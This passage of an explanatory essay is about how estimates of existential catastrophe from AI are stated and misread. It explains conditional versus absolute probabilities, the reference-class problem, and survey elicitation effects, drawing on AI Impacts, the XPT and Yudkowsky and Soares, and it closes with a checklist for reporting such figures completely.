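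The 12% is probably a little high even as a conditional estimate. The division is correct only if every AI catastrophe in the forecasts happens in a future with AGI by 2070. Some might follow from AGI that arrived in the 2080s, or from less capable systems, and their probability should have been subtracted before dividing.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* states a conditional claim in its title. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that P(everyone dies | someone builds superintelligence) is close to 1. The book limits this claim to superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques" and on something like today's understanding of AI, as Scher and colleagues quote it. The claim is compatible with a low P(C). Someone could be 99% sure of it and still put the risk from this route at about 10%, if they thought an effective worldwide ban had a 90% chance of lasting until the techniques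 were much better.

Readers who take the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as a prediction that everyone will die miss the book's point, which is that people should stop anyone from building superintelligence. They might also reject the claim for the wrong reason. Evidence that superintelligence is a long way off, or that governments will forbid it, lowers the probability that anyone will build it but doesn't count against the claim about what would happen if someone did. To dispute that claim, a critic has to argue that people could build superintelligence with something like current methods and survive. Lists of P(doom) estimates put Yudkowsky at over 95%, but a figure that high also requires the belief that someone will probably build it.

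### False reassurance

The opposite mistake is to treat a low absolute figure as evidence that the condition would be harmless. Few people die in avalanches, mainly because few people ski on dangerous slopes, so the low death rate does not show that skiing on one is safe.

*The Economics of p(doom)* includes a scenario called "We Just Won't Build Unfriendly AI", which illustrates views like those of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. It has a 50% chance that transformative AI arrives, a 1% chance that it then takes over, and a total risk of existential catastrophe of about 0.01%. The paper stresses that these numbers are its own, not LeCun's. In this scenario, the chance of a takeover is 0.5%, so the chance of an existential catastrophe if one happens is 0.01% divided by 0.5%, or about 2%. That is about 200 times the total risk. Someone who accepted the scenario could reasonably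 worry little today but a great deal on learning that a takeover had begun.

This mistake becomes more serious as the condition becomes more likely. Bengio gave his 20% in 2023, when he thought the chance of human-level AI within a decade was at most 50%. A reader in late 2026 who now expects such AI within a few years, but otherwise trusts Bengio's judgement, should use a figure closer to 40%. It would be the same mistake to quote the superforecasters' 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100 as evidence that they consider AGI safe, although their estimate given AGI by 2070 was also low, at 1%.

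### What readers make of a probability

People easily misunderstand a percentage, such as a chance of rain, when nobody tells them what it is a percentage of. In a 2005 study, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked pedestrians in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow means. The standard meaning is that it rains on 30% of the days with that forecast. New York was the only city where a majority chose that answer. In the European cities, many people thought it would rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the region.

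The missing information is called the reference class, the set of cases that the percentage counts. Rain forecasters could specify it by saying "on three out of ten days like tomorrow". Existential catastrophe has no such set of days, so it is even easier for readers to supply their own reference class. For example, "median 5%" means that the researcher in the middle of the range gives an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance, and AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* warns against reading it as 5% of researchers expecting that outcome. In 2022, nearly half of the respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 10% or more.

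Another experiment, on existential risk from AI, tested how people state probabilities rather than how they read them. Grace and colleagues write that the researchers behind the XPT asked college graduates for the chance that AI would cause human extinction. Some of the graduates first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Their answers were lower than the other graduates' by a factor of nearly a million.

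If the AI Impacts respondents were equally sensitive, their 5% might mean very little, but Grace doubts they were. She argues that someone who meant one in a million and felt obliged to write a whole number would write 0% or 1%, and that respondents who had thought most about the subject gave similar or slightly higher answers. She also notes that, as far as she knows, only one study has found so large an effect. These are reasonable grounds for thinking that most respondents probably meant something like 5%, but they don't show that the figure is accurate.

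None of these experiments tests whether readers notice the condition in an estimate of existential catastrophe, or what they assume when no condition is stated, and there seems to be no experiment that does. One would be cheap to run. One group would read "a 15% risk if AGI arrives by 2070", another would read "a 15% risk from AGI", and both would say how likely they now thought the catastrophe was. Until someone does this, the evidence that readers take conditional figures as absolute comes from how writers have used them, which shows that the mistake happens but not how often.

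### What a complete statement contains

A reader can use an estimate of existential catastrophe properly only if it comes with the following:

- The outcome, in words that distinguish extinction from disempowerment and from disasters that humanity could recover from.
- The deadline for the outcome. If the condition has its own deadline, the statement needs both.
- The condition, including any assumption about how governments and companies respond. If there is no condition, it helps to say so.
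- The same person's or group's probability for the condition, or a note that they did not give one.
- Who made the estimate and when. For a group, this includes the number of people who answered that question and whether the figure is a median or a mean.

The last item affects how much weight a survey deserves. Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, speculated that junior researchers and people keen to be heard were more likely to reply. Grace answers that the median was also 5% among respondents who had given the social impacts of such machines little or no thought. Readers can't judge that dispute if they are told only that the respondents were "AI experts".

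The sentence that *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* copied from AI Impacts says that the median respondent puts the probability of an extremely bad long-run effect from advanced AI at 5%. A complete version would be:

In a 2022 survey, 559 machine learning researchers estimated the probability that the long-run impact on humanity will be extremely bad, for example human extinction, assuming that machines will some day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their median estimate was 5%, with no deadline. Nobody asked them how likely such machines were to exist eventually, but the survey's combined forecast was a 50% chance by about 2060 if science continued without major disruption.

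That is too long for a headline, but a headline can include the condition, as in "If AI ever outdoes humans at everything, typical researcher sees 5% risk of disaster".
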